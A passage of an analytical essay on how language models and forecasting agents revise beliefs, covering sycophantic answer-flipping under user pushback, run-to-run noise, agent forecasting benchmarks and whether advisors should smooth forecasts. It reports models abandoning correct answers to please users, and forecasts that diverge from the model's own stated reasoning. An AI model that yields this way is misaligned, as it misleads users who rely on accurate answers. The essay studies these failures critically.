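Some change was warranted in that experiment, because advice from an adviser with a known accuracy is evidence. A user who only asks "Are you sure?" provides very little evidence. If users question wrong answers twice as often as right ones, the question is 3 decibans of evidence against the answer. Confidence of 90% should then fall to 82%, which is a reason to check the answer but not to abandon it.

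Models often abandon an answer when a user questions it, even without new evidence. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Laban and colleagues, in which asking "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Small open models still do much the same. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model gave up 42% and 43% of their correct answers under several kinds of pushback. The same pushback corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong answers.

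Stating a wrong answer adds to the pressure. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) told four small models "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, then asked if they were sure. On average over four sets of questions, the models abandoned correct answers 74%, 71%, 50% and 17% of the time. Qwen3-8B was the most resistant, at 17%, but it has about as many parameters as the Llama model that gave way 71% of the time, so size alone doesn't determine how easily a model gives way.

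*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) has the best measurements for commercial models. It tested eleven, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each conversation contained a question, an answer and one line from the user, followed by a request to answer again. A matching conversation left out the user's line, so the researchers could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. The next table shows how much the user's line increased the rate of changed verdicts, in percentage points, for four of the models on 240 short moral dilemmas.

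| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, how easily an opposing opinion moved a model was almost unrelated to how easily a bare challenge did. A single figure for "sycophancy" therefore depends heavily on what the user says. Claude Opus 5 hardly moved with either.

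The effect of an opposing opinion also depends on the choice of questions. Huang and Zhang first asked each model every question 21 times to find those on which its answers were divided. On those questions, the effect was about 40 points larger than on questions where all 21 answers agreed. *Who Flips?* (2026) likewise found that models that expressed more uncertainty at first were more likely to change their answers when challenged. Some of this is reasonable, since even a small revision can take a model from 52% to below 50%. But Claude Sonnet 5 also changed its verdict 17.5 points more often on questions that it had answered the same way every time.

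Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the researchers also used arithmetic, where a change of mind can be right or wrong. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. For most of the polite challenges, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and those replies usually ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without recalculating, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would make both models look sycophantic, even though Sonnet was checking its work.

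Nine of the eleven models did little or no reasoning before they answered. Since recalculating helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 so much, models that reason first may give in less often on questions they can check. They can't check their answers to forecasting questions this way, because nobody can verify those answers yet.

Training a model to stand firm can make it worse at using evidence. Ma and colleagues trained their four models to keep correct answers under pressure, then showed them reference notes that contradicted their wrong answers. For three of the models, the training reduced yielding in all twelve combinations of model and question set, but in nine of the twelve it also made the models worse at using evidence. In the most extreme case, a Llama model yielded 33 points less often and corrected itself 54 points less often. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had yielded least to begin with, and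 the training made it yield more. Rewarding both resistance to pressure and use of evidence reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

### How much a user's opinion should count

Counting changed answers is a coarse way to measure changed beliefs. A forecast that drops from 95% to 55% after an objection still gives the same answer, while one that drops from 51% to 49% counts as a reversal. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured probabilities instead, on tasks that included predicting how a conversation would end.

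A user's opinion can be evidence, so not every move towards the user's view is sycophancy. Suppose a model gives a claim a 70% probability, then raises it to 95% after hearing that the user believes it. That change is right only if the user would be about eight times as likely to hold this opinion if the claim were true as if it were false. An expert's opinion might be evidence that strong, but a stranger's guess wouldn't be.

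To separate sycophancy from ordinary trust, the researchers attributed the same opinion to an unnamed third person in one prompt and to the user in another. If a model shifts its prediction more when the opinion is the user's, the content of the opinion can't explain the difference. The larger shift could still be reasonable if the model had grounds to think the user was better informed, but the prompts gave it none. Several models did shift more for the user, much like the bias towards the user in *BayesBench*.

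The researchers also asked each model for its prior and likelihoods, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability these implied. In models that already reacted too strongly to evidence, deferring to the user usually increased the error. In models that reacted too weakly, it sometimes reduced the error because the two mistakes offset each other. A lower error after a user gives an opinion therefore doesn't prove that the model weighed that opinion properly.

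### Different answers from one run to the next

Even when nobody disputes its forecast, a model may give a different one if asked the same question again, because it chooses its words partly at random. The typical difference is small in some settings. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), researchers asked each model six times whether each of 150 late-stage cancer trials would be completed. For the typical trial, the standard deviation between runs was about 2 percentage points for every model.

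That figure is a median, so it doesn't show some very large differences. A DeepSeek model gave the same forecast all six times in 43% of trials but jumped between 0% and 100% in 21% of them.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found similar overall stability in forecasts based on 6,075 survey responses. The researchers asked for each forecast three times, and differences between the repeated answers accounted for only about 4% of the total variation. This means the random spread was about a fifth of the overall spread. That is small enough for comparing respondents, but it could still exceed the revision that a typical news item warrants.

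Forecasters that search the web seem to vary more. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. One run had a Brier score of 0.152, and the average of ten runs scored 0.142. The size of this improvement gives a rough estimate of the variation. If the variance between runs is $\sigma^2$, averaging $n$ independent runs should improve the Brier score by

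$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

An improvement of 0.010 with ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 10.5 points. This estimate is indirect, and a few questions with very large differences could account for much of it. Some of the variation may also come from the runs finding different articles, in which case they did not all have the same evidence.

### What averaging does to jitter

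If an automated forecaster starts from scratch every morning, differences between runs make its forecasts jitter from day to day. Averaging several runs divides this jitter by the square root of their number, so four runs halve it and ten reduce it by about two-thirds. The table shows what to expect over 30 daily revisions without news if a single run has a standard deviation of 2 or 10.5 points, assuming that errors are independent from one day to the next.

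| Standard deviation of one run | Runs averaged each day | Typical daily change | Extra movement over 30 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 2.8 points | 0.024 |
| 2 points | 10 | 0.9 points | 0.002 |
| 10.5 points | 1 | 15 points | 0.66 |
| 10.5 points | 10 | 4.7 points | 0.066 |

A forecast that starts at 50% should have a total movement of 0.25, on average, before the question resolves. With the larger variation and one run a day, a month of jitter would add more than twice that. A user would see the forecast change by around 15 points a day for no reason. Averaging ten runs would cut the extra movement to a tenth, but users could still mistake the remaining changes for reactions to minor news.

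Anyone testing how models revise their forecasts has to allow for the same noise. Suppose a news item should move a forecast by 5 points. If a single run varies by 2 points, an evaluator would need about two runs before the news and two after it for that change to be twice its standard error. If a single run varies by 10.5 points, the evaluator would need about 35 runs before and 35 after.

Averaging removes only errors that differ between runs. If every run shifts toward the same user's view or becomes too fixed on the same opinion, the average will too. Averaging also doesn't guarantee that related forecasts are consistent. In the GPT-5.1 experiment, averaging ten runs reduced contradictions between forecasts by about half. An example of such a contradiction is giving a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%.

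Showing the model its previous forecast takes less compute and also reduces jitter, but it may make the model overconfident. Kumaran and colleagues found that when GPT-4o received no advice, it changed 35% of its answers if it couldn't see them and 0.7% if it could. Seeing the answer removed nearly all the random switching, but it also left the model 14 points too confident. A model that sees its previous forecast may therefore produce smooth forecasts partly because it has become harder to persuade.

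## Forecasting agents observed as they revise

In the tests on news and biological findings, researchers chose the evidence and put it in the prompt. A forecasting agent, meaning a language model that can search the web and open pages, has to find its own evidence. If its forecast doesn't change after important news, the agent may never have searched for the news, may have opened the wrong page, or may have read the right page and given it too little weight. Researchers can rarely tell which happened from the forecasts alone.

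The martingale property still applies to an agent that chooses its own searches. An agent that looks only for articles supporting a forecast will usually find some, so each one deserves little weight. If the agent treats them as a fair sample of the news, its forecasts will drift predictably towards the view it set out to confirm.

### Hourly estimates of the US economy

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LiveMacroEval, a test in which agents estimate sixteen US economic indicators, including GDP, inflation, unemployment and house sales, every hour before their official release. The four agents were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B, and all could search the web. They estimated figures released between December 1, 2025 and May 5, 2026, starting in the last week of the month that each figure describes.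 The models couldn't have memorised the figures, because nobody had published them yet.

On a combined score that gives more weight to the indicators that move share prices most, GPT-5 tied with the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. Qwen3-80B did no better than a simple statistical model whose forecasts never changed, so hourly web access gave it no overall advantage.

The prompt doesn't include any earlier estimate, so the model forecasts from scratch each hour. Its answers show what a user would see by asking the same question every hour, but not how a model revises a forecast it remembers making.

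### What happened on April 8

The main example is the inflation figure for March 2026. GPT-5's estimates were around 2.7% in early April, then jumped to about 3% within a few hours on April 8. During those hours, the government reported at 10:30 a.m. that petrol stocks had fallen by 1.59 million barrels, compared with an expected 1.40 million, and the Federal Reserve published minutes at 2 p.m. that warned of higher inflation. The official figure, released on April 10, was 3.3%.

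The table summarizes each agent's estimates over the six days before April 8 and gives its final estimate. The spread is the width of the range containing the middle half of an agent's hourly estimates.

| Agent | Median estimate, April 2–7 | Spread | Final estimate | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 0.40 points | 3.30% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 0.25 points | 3.42% | +0.12 points |
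| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 0.10 points | 3.20% | −0.10 points |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 0.05 points | 2.70% | −0.60 points |

GPT-5's answers varied so much from hour to hour that a single estimate of 3% would have meant little. But the whole cluster of estimates moved, so the change probably wasn't just noise.

The change is harder to defend as a response to the two reports. The stock figures covered the week ending April 3, while the inflation figure covered March, and information on March petrol prices was already public. Petrol makes up about 2.9% of the index, so for petrol alone to explain a 0.3-point rise in the overall inflation forecast, GPT-5 would have had to raise its estimate of petrol inflation by about 10 points. Zhao and colleagues consider this plausible because petrol prices had risen 18.9% over the year. But that rise is a reason for a high estimate from the start, and a small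 surprise in the stock figures is a weak reason to add 10 points in an afternoon.

Others had reached the same conclusion before GPT-5. The researchers also simulated hourly bets on ranges of inflation at the real prices on Polymarket. Over the 128 hours for the March figure, a bet that paid $1 if inflation was 2.8% or more, the winning range, cost about 99 cents on average. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's estimate, which uses daily oil prices and weekly petrol prices, was in that range the whole time, and so was Qwen3-235B's. GPT-5's was there only about a third of the time. Its jump on April 8 therefore looks more like late use of old evidence than a quick response to new evidence. GPT-5 may also have found an article previewing the release, but this can't be checked because the researchers didn't record what the agents searched for.

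### Frozen in one place and hasty in another

Qwen3-235B forecast March inflation well but unemployment badly. It kept a stale estimate of 3.9% unemployment across two months of figures, while the true rate was 4.3 to 4.4%. Repeating February's published rate would have put its March estimate within 0.1 points of the true rate.

The same model also revised a forecast it should have left alone. It found news of an early-March oil shock and correctly judged that the shock would push inflation up, but it applied the effect to the wrong month, raising its estimate for February to 2.7% or more. The shock came too late to affect February's inflation much, and the actual figure was 2.4%.

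Qwen3-80B's estimates for March inflation stayed close to 2.6%, which was that month's rate excluding food and energy. The researchers therefore think the model was tracking that measure and missing the rise in energy prices, though its steady estimates could be mistaken for confidence. Depending on the indicator, one model's errors can look like revising too little, revising too hastily or misreading the question, and an average over all sixteen indicators would hide these differences.

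### Finding the evidence or weighing it

Zhao and colleagues checked whether failed searches were to blame by letting GPT-5 continue for five days after three of the releases. Its estimates matched the official figures within a day, and they conclude that poor retrieval is unlikely to be the main problem before a release. That conclusion gives the agent's searching too much credit, because a newly published inflation rate is widely reported and easy to find. Before the release, an agent has to work out which of many minor statistics matter and then find them.

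Another of their checks raises a doubt about GPT-5's revisions. The researchers tested whether GPT-5 was copying official estimates by checking whether its largest revisions came within 24 hours of an update to GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of GDP. The largest revisions came at those times slightly less often than its other revisions did, which is good evidence against copying. But GDPNow changes when important economic data come out, which is when a forecaster should be making large revisions. Many of GPT-5's large revisions may therefore have been jitter, although the 48-hour window around each update is too wide to be sure.

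GPT-5's explanations suggest that some errors arise after the model has the evidence. The researchers collected 7,078 explanations from runs covering June to August 2026. Of these, 604 contained both a checkable calculation and a forecast, and in 69.5% of those the forecast differed from the calculated number. In one, GPT-5 started from GDP of $24,066 billion and applied growth of 1.3% to get $24,379 billion. It then chose to "shave modestly" and answered $24,050 billion, a slight contraction from the starting point. The 1.3% was also an annual rate, so one quarter's growth should have given about $24,144 billion. The researchers' check covered only the arithmetic, which was correct. Such explanations may also not accurately describe how a model reached its answer.

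### Departing from the consensus

In July and August 2026, the researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 run with a plain prompt, with a financial-analysis plug-in, and as a team of agents. In the team, one agent gathered figures, a second checked them independently and a third combined the results. The researchers measured how far each version's final estimates were from the economists' consensus, in units of the typical past surprise for each indicator. On average, the actual figures differed from the consensus by 0.62, the plain prompt's estimates by 0.97 and the team's by 0.26.

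A small departure isn't automatically better. Let $\kappa$ be the size of a forecaster's departures from the consensus relative to the actual surprises, and let $\phi$ measure how well the two line up, from −1 to 1. Then

$$\frac{\text{forecaster's squared error}}{\text{consensus's squared error}} = 1+\kappa^2-2\kappa\phi.$$

The forecaster beats the consensus only if $\kappa$ is less than $2\phi$, and does best when $\kappa=\phi$. With indicators weighted by their effect on share prices, the team had a $\kappa$ of 0.21 and a $\phi$ of 0.19, so $\kappa$ was almost exactly the right size for its modest skill. Its squared error was about 4% below the consensus's.

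For the plain prompt, $\kappa$ was 0.72 and $\phi$ was −0.59, giving a squared error 2.4 times the consensus's. Its departures from the consensus tended to be in the wrong direction, so making them smaller would have reduced the error but could never have brought it below the consensus's. The team's advantage over the plain prompt was statistically clear on this measure, but not when the researchers scored the estimates by how well they predicted share prices. The sample was also small, covering only one month of releases.

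Zhao and colleagues suggest that combining two independent estimates shrinks the departures. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because even if the plain prompt's departures were pure noise, averaging two of them would reduce 0.97 only to about 0.69. Reaching 0.26 would require averaging about fourteen. The team of agents may have stayed closer to published forecasts. It made 173 searches in a typical run, and the consensus in this comparison was on a public website. The researchers' tests for copying covered only the earlier single agents.

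### Agents that keep a written belief

Some agents write down their current forecast and the reasons for it as they work. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes one such agent, Kevin Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. After every search, it writes down a *belief state*, which contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The agent has up to ten steps before it must submit a forecast.

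Murphy tested it on 400 questions that ForecastBench had issued in October and November 2025, with filters to remove pages published later. To isolate the effect of the belief state, he ran the same agent with and without it, using three models. The scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Model | Score without a belief state | Change with a belief state | 95% interval for the change |
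|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 to +4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +1.1 to +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

The belief state helped both Gemini models, mainly on questions from prediction markets, but did not help GPT-5.4. It also made the Gemini models' forecasts vary less between runs. On market questions, the standard deviation between runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. This explains little of the gain in accuracy, because Murphy averaged five runs for each question, which already removed most of the noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score on these questions improved by about 0.020, and less noise would account for roughly 0.002 of that.

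The agents could see the market price in their prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than simply repeating that price when it had no belief state, but better when it had one. Writing down a probability at every step may have kept the model from moving away from a good starting point as it gathered more search results. Murphy also suggests it may have led to better searches, but the experiment couldn't test this.

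If an agent's belief state summarizes the evidence well, the agent should not need the full search history. In a smaller test, Murphy deleted the older search results after each step, leaving Gemini 3.1 Pro with only its latest belief state and latest result. The model scored 75.1, compared with 72.7 with the full history. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the deletions did any harm.

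### When a program applies Bayes' rule

Murphy also tried replacing the model's judgment with an explicit calculation. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical it would be if it were not. A program used the ratio of the two ratings as the likelihood ratio and added up the logarithms of these ratios across the search results.

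This did much worse than letting the model state a new probability. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the model's own judgment and 63.1 for ignoring the search results. Even the best version needed the weight of all evidence cut to 35% of its calculated value. Murphy chose that figure using the same questions, which should have inflated the method's score.

The correction suggests that the method was counting repeated facts several times. The best weight was only 5% when the ratings ignored earlier results, but rose to 35% when the rating model was also given a summary of the evidence so far. The ratings were also crude stand-ins for real likelihoods, so the failure is stronger evidence against this way of estimating likelihoods than against Bayes' rule.

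### One forecast, step by step

In one of Murphy's examples, an agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, and the answer turned out to be No. The agent started at 50% and lowered its forecast to 5% after reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It went up to 65% when it found that President Trump had signed an order and Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed at 65% through seven more steps, during which it learned that WorldAtlas used static map images. It dropped to 28% only when it submitted its forecast, reasoning that such images take years to update.

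The last revision was sensible but late, since the agent already had the evidence. The stream's movement before the outcome was 0.70, nearly three times the initial uncertainty of 0.25. One stream can't prove overreaction, and Murphy picked this run because the agent noticed something in it that it had missed in the other four. A user given the average of all five forecasts, 57%, would have received a much worse answer.

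### Training an agent to revise

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) train an agent to keep a written belief. The agent, DeepForecaster, is built from an open model with 35 billion parameters and decides when to update that belief. With each update, the system deletes the raw search results, and the model continues with only the question and its notes.

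During training, another model graded each stretch of research without knowing the outcome. One of its fifteen criteria was whether the change in probability was in proportion to the new evidence, and an unchanged forecast could get full marks if nothing warranted a revision. The researchers did not reward correct outcomes because they had found that forecasts with mistakes such as overstated evidence and unsupported updates predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. They had checked 150 forecasts by existing agents, but these covered only 30 questions.

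The researchers tested two versions, trained with different algorithms, on live questions in August and September 2026. The table gives the average Brier scores of each version's first and last written beliefs.

| Questions | Version | First belief | Last belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | PPO | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| ForecastBench (229) | GRPO | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| FutureX, easiest level (53) | PPO | 0.153 | 0.133 |
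| FutureX, easiest level (53) | GRPO | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Polymarket (126) | PPO | 0.177 | 0.147 |
| Polymarket (126) | GRPO | 0.187 | 0.153 |

Research improved the forecasts in five of the six rows. The PPO version gained little in the last quarter of its research, so it could probably have stopped sooner. On ForecastBench, the GRPO version's average confidence in the answer it rated more likely rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its score got worse by 0.007. A change that small on 229 questions could be luck, but a well-calibrated forecaster who becomes more certain should also become more accurate.

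On the Polymarket questions, scores improved by about 0.03 while confidence rose by only 1.6 points. The agents improved mostly by correcting mistakes, not by becoming more confident in their first answers. For example, one question asked whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in the week of August 31. The PPO version found a report of a daily high of $189.33 and forecast a 98% chance. It then noticed that the rules counted only prices after betting opened, and that the high might have come too early. It also saw that traders favoured No. Its forecast fell to 58%, then 47%, then 45%, and the answer was No.

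That is a fall of almost 18 decibans, and most of it came from reading the rules more closely. The agent was right to revise, but its original 98% was a mistake. If a forecaster's 98% forecasts are sound, fewer than 4% of them should ever fall to 45% or below, because no forecast can rise above 100% to make up for such falls. One example can't show how often the agent makes this mistake, but counting falls of this size would be an easy way to check.

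In another example, the GRPO version raised its forecast from 4% to 95% that a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". It had found that a main character was half-leprechaun, but it had also found a high market price and explicitly used it. In both examples, part of the improvement came from looking up other forecasters' predictions.

The PPO version had the best final Brier score of any agent on the Polymarket questions, at 0.147. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.153, Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.172 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.205. The market did better than all of them, at 0.134. The comparison was live and included recent large models, but none of those models had the written belief state, and GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort. It did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Chai and colleagues measured whether the trained model's forecasts were better, but not whether its revisions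 were closer to the right size.

### Falling behind the market

Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collects new forecasts from models at scheduled times before an event. A separate search program gives every model the same sources, so differences between models can't come from their searches. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when the event was far off, but the market's scores were clearly better in the last hours.

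The researchers attribute this to traders taking in breaking news faster. Missing news is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models' prompts also included the latest market prices, and a model that repeated the price would have done as well as the market. The models also tend to make less extreme forecasts than the market. This may contribute, because it reduces accuracy most near the end, when the right forecast is often close to 0 or 100%.

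About three-quarters of the events were sports, where the market may stay open during the game, so the gap may be smaller for slower-moving questions. These results come from 2025 models.

### Revising over minutes and over weeks

These studies measure two kinds of revision. Within one research session, the world hardly changes, and the agent is catching up with what others already know. Over days or weeks, the agent has to notice new events and decide how much they matter.

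| Study | Period of revision | Who finds the evidence | Does the model see its earlier forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* | One session of up to ten steps | The agent | Yes |
| Chai and colleagues | One session | The agent | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Every hour for up to several weeks | The agent | No |
| *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | Scheduled times before the event | A separate search program | No |

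None of the four follows an agent that remembers its forecast and revises it for weeks, so the belief-state results don't show that written notes would work over that time. Notes might keep a forecast steady when nothing has happened, but they could also preserve an early mistake, and models become overconfident when they can see their own earlier answers. *FutureSim* (2026) comes closer by replaying real events in order while agents keep a set of probabilities for each question. It reports that leading agents revise less well than they could, but treats its scores as a minimum because better tools might improve them.

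Zhao and colleagues examined when GPT-5 made its largest revisions and whether agents' revisions matched revisions to official estimates. They did not run the movement test or check whether revisions predicted errors, so we can't yet tell from their hourly record whether the agents revised too much or too little on average. Chai and colleagues report accuracy and confidence at each stage, but they don't report movement either.

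The hourly estimates are public, so anyone could run the error-on-revision test on them. The movement test would also need the agents' uncertainty, but they gave only single numbers. Averaging each day's estimates first would keep noise between fresh hourly answers from looking like overreaction. With a spread like GPT-5's in early April, this would reduce the typical random error from about 0.3 points to 0.06. The number of outcomes is a harder limit, because sixteen indicators over five months give at most 80 official figures to compare with the hundreds of thousands of estimates.

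## What good updating would mean for an AI advisor

People usually ask for a forecast because they have a decision to make. An error then matters only if it leads to a worse decision, but even a small revision can be expensive if it makes someone drop one plan and pay for another.

### When a revision is worth acting on

Suppose a shop owner can pay 30 for flood protection that would prevent a loss of 100. Without protection, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of a flood, so protection is worth buying if that probability is above 0.3.

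Now suppose the owner can buy protection or cancel it for a full refund at any time, but every change of plan costs 5. Buying then costs 35 in total, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.35. Cancelling returns 30 minus the fee, or 25, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.35, the owner should keep the current plan.

If the right probability stays at 0.30 while the forecast alternates daily between 0.27 and 0.33, an owner who acts on every crossing of 0.3 will change plans nine times in ten days. The fees come to 45, more than the protection costs. An owner who applies the band from 0.25 to 0.35 pays no fees. The jitter worsens the Brier score by only 0.0009 a day.

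The band works only if it is wider than the jitter. The table gives the expected fees over 30 daily forecasts, assuming the right probability stays at 0.30 and each day's error is independent. The errors of 2 and 10.5 points are the run-to-run variations estimated earlier for two kinds of forecasting model, and averaging ten runs reduces the 10.5 points to 3.3.

| Typical error of a day's forecast | Fees when acting on every crossing of 0.3 | Fees when applying the band |
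|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 75 | 1 |
| 3.3 points | 75 | 10 |
| 10.5 points | 75 | 48 |

If an owner can pay 35 for protection against a loss of 100, protection is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 0.35. When the right probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 but the forecast stays at 0.2, the owner remains unprotected and faces an expected loss of 60 instead of paying 35. When it rises from 0.4 to 0.8 but the forecast stays at 0.4, the stale forecast adds the same amount to the expected Brier score, but the owner has already bought protection and loses nothing more. An advisor therefore can't tell which revisions matter to a user without knowing the user's costs.

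The band also leaves out the value of waiting. Under it, an unprotected owner should buy protection when the probability of a flood is 0.36. But suppose tomorrow's news will settle whether the flood is coming, the flood can't arrive before then, and protection will still cost the same. An owner who waits will pay 35 only if the flood is coming, so the expected cost is 0.36 × 35, or 12.6. An owner who buys now will pay 35 if the flood is coming and 10 if it isn't, because they can cancel tomorrow and lose only the two fees. The expected cost of buying now is therefore 19. So users need to know when important evidence is due as well as the current probability.

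### Whether an advisor should smooth its forecasts

An advisor could spare users some of these reversals by *smoothing*, that is, moving its reported forecast only part of the way towards its current estimate. Weather forecasters face a similar choice. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) treats consistency between successive forecasts as good practice, and some forecasters hesitate to revise a forecast for fear of losing the public's trust.

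*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes a case from Washington State in October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of historic winds for Saturday. By late Friday the chance of extreme winds was clearly falling, but the forecasters didn't immediately downgrade the forecast. Saturday was merely windy, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

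Forecasters may also smooth their predictions to protect their reputations. Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, argues that people who want to look reliable may avoid revisions that contradict their earlier estimates, so their stated beliefs move more slowly than their real ones.

Smoothing hides information when it matters most. Suppose the right probability of a flood jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, and the advisor closes a quarter of the remaining gap each day. It reports 0.30, then 0.375, then 0.43. An unprotected owner who applies the band will buy protection a day late. Anyone who knows the rule can add four times the first rise to 0.2 and get the real estimate of 0.6, so smoothing misleads only those who don't know about it. It also makes revisions predictable, because an informed reader who sees one rise can expect another.

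Rational forecasts can also drift steadily, so steady drift doesn't prove that a forecaster is smoothing. In an example from *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023), later evidence was more likely to raise than to lower a 60% forecast that Emmanuel Macron would be re-elected president of France.

Smoothing can also happen by accident. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* suggests this as one possible reason for a community forecast that fell day after day early in a war. An average that includes old forecasts falls only gradually as new ones arrive. If 20 people forecast 80%, events then cut the right probability to 10%, and two new people forecast 10% each day, the average will still be 45% after ten days.

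An AI advisor that averaged today's forecast with last week's would also be slow to reflect new evidence. Averaging the forecasts from ten runs on today's evidence reduces random variation without that delay.

Earlier runs can still improve today's estimate if little has happened since. Suppose a single run has a typical error of 10.5 percentage points and the right probability typically changes by 2 points a day. A standard statistical filter would then give today's run a weight of about 17% and the previous estimate about 83%. The combined figure is the advisor's best estimate, so reporting it hides nothing. But these weights are only suitable for ordinary days. If the right probability jumped from 0.2 to 0.6, the filtered forecast would typically take three days to pass 0.35. An advisor that uses such a filter should therefore give today's runs much more weight when major news arrives.

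*Update more slowly!* makes a different argument for caution. It claims that people often underreact and overreact because they start revising before they have thought about the evidence. In its example, a self-described psychic correctly predicts three heads in a row when flipping her own coin. Three correct guesses would be fairly strong evidence of psychic ability if the coin were fair, but a two-headed coin would explain them just as well. This is a good reason to think before changing an estimate, but it doesn't justify an advisor reporting a number it no longer believes.

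The better policy is to report the current best estimate and put the caution in the rule for when to act on it. Users have different costs, so no single amount of smoothing suits them all. Someone who can change plans for free needs the full revision immediately, while the shop owner can ignore a move from 28% to 33%. An advisor that knows the owner's costs could report 33% and add that the current plan is still best unless the forecast passes 35%. The main risk is that people will react to every change anyway. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

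### How people react when forecasts change

The main practical argument for smoothing is that forecasters may lose people's trust without it. Burgeno and Joslyn tested this in three experiments with 363, 162 and 158 students. Each student saw Monday's and Tuesday's snow forecasts for Wednesday, advised a school whether to close, and then learned how much snow fell. Students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

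Both inconsistency and inaccuracy lowered trust, but inaccuracy lowered it more. In the first experiment, average trust was 3.21 for consistent forecasts and 3.07 for inconsistent ones, compared with 3.35 for accurate ones and 2.93 for inaccurate ones. Forecasters who hold back a revision risk being consistently wrong, so the most relevant comparison is between a forecast that changed to the right amount and one that stayed wrong. People trusted the changed forecast more in all three experiments, although the difference in the third could be due to chance.

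The third experiment also gives the best evidence on whether people punish justified revisions as much as needless ones. When Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's and was wrong, Monday's had been right, so the revision had made the forecast worse.

| Tuesday's forecast | Average trust if it matched Monday's | Average trust if it differed from Monday's |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.70 | 3.21 |
| Wrong | 3.11 | 2.89 |

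After the snow fell, students trusted helpful revisions more than harmful ones (3.21 compared with 2.89). Helpful revisions still scored well below forecasts that were right from the start, but some of that gap is reasonable, because a source that is right two days ahead is more useful than one that is right only the day before. Before the outcome was known, students couldn't tell good revisions from bad ones, and they rated inconsistent forecasts slightly lower overall than consistent ones (3.01 compared with 3.33).

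More realistic forecasts produced a different result in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), where 398 students judged 130 pairs of forecasts based on records from a real snowstorm. Each extra inch of difference between the two forecasts raised the odds of a higher trust rating by about 8%, while each inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by about 15%.

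The researchers suggest that changing forecasts may have alerted students to the uncertainty. But the result may depend on the storm. Most of the changed forecasts had gone up, and in 72% of those cases the snowfall exceeded even the second forecast. Fewer changes than in the earlier experiments crossed the six-inch threshold for closing a school, so they mattered less to the decision.

The students' decision resembled the shop owner's. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for leaving it open in heavy snow, so closing was worthwhile when the probability of heavy snow was above one-third. Half of the students saw this probability as well as the expected amount of snow. They trusted the forecasts more and made slightly better decisions, which supports giving users probabilities. However, the students decided only once, after the second forecast, so the experiment can't show how people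 behave when they are tempted to change plans after each revision.

### Reasons, trends and reputations

An explanation can reduce the penalty for changing advice. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) had people read short passages about COVID-19 guidance that emphasized either consistency or change. In a first study of 300 people, emphasizing change lowered ratings of health authorities' expertise by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In a second study of 1,399 people, some participants first read a 98-word message explaining that good guidance changes as the evidence improves.

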